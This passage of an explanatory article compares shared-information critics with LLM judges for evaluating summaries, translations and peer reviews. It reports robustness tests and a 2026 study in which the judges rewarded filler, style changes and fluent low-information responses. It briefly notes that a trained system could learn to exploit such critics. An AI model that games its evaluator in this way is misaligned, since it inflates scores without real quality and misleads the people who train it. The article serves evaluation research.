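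The AUC for the same-source question averaged 0.73. It was 0.70 to 0.77 for translations and summaries, but only 0.54 for peer reviews. When GPT-4o mini judged quality instead, its AUC averaged 0.66, even though it also had a reference text and the researchers combined its verdicts over many comparisons. Judging quality gave a higher AUC than the same-source question on only one of the ten datasets.

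The same-source question was also more robust to superficial changes. The researchers altered summaries of Reddit posts in four ways, such as changing the case of some letters or adding meaningless text. The same-source question's AUC fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76, while the AUC for the quality judge with a reference ranged from 0.54 to 0.67. These changes were fixed, so a system that learned to exploit the critic might lower the AUC further.

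An AUC near 0.75 is too low to trust a verdict on one pair of responses, but averaging over many gives a much clearer result. Robertson averaged each system's scores over 200 medical papers and compared four faithful systems with 15 problematic ones. The AUC was 0.983, meaning the averages ranked 59 of the 60 possible pairs correctly. A similar analysis of peer reviews reached only 0.65. Two honest reviewers may write about different parts of the same paper, so their reviews can have little in common even if both are good.

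### Why shared information is not the same as quality

Robertson and Koyejo defend the method by arguing that a system can't increase the information its response shares with another response just by rewriting it, because rewriting can only preserve or lose information about the source. But the argument doesn't cover a system that goes back to the source and adds every detail it can find, which would make its response easier to match and might make it much less useful. A response can also be easy to match and wrong, since a summary that reverses the article's conclusion still mentions the same people and events.

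*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by comparing several metrics on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Every metric scored a response using a reference response. The study measured how well the scores correlated with human ratings on four datasets, whether the scores fell when a response lost or misrepresented information (37 tests), and whether they rose when someone changed the style or tone or added filler (30 tests).

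| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Degradations missed, of 37 | Manipulations rewarded, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source question, whole response | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Same method, statement by statement | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |

The original same-source question measured quality poorly. On two of the three peer-review datasets, its score did not fall significantly when the researchers reversed the reviewer's verdict. On five of the seven datasets, its score did not fall significantly when they cut the response to a small fraction of its length. In both cases, the altered responses still contained enough information to identify their source.

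Its perfect record against manipulation is also less impressive than it looks. A metric passed a manipulation test if its score did not rise significantly, so a metric that gave every response the same score would pass all 30 tests and miss all 37 degradations. The original question tends to give different responses the same score, because it compares each response with one matching and one unrelated reference and so has only three possible scores.

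The statement-by-statement version is more convincing. It splits each reference into separate claims and checks whether the response supports them, then subtracts the support for claims from an unrelated reference. This version missed only three degradations, so a general lack of sensitivity can't explain why it rewarded no manipulations. The choice of model can't explain it either, because the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewarded 20 of the 30 manipulations when it judged quality directly. However, the statement-by-statement version matched human ratings less closely than all four AI judges on three of the four datasets.

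The judges had a different weakness. Xu and colleagues replaced some responses with fluent ones written from very little information, such as only the question or the opening of an article. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored these replacements higher than the originals on three datasets, by 1.18 standard deviations on medical questions. The metrics based on shared information did not score them significantly higher on any dataset. So if a judge scores a response highly but the statement-by-statement test finds little in common with the reference, a person should read the response before anyone uses the judge's score for training.
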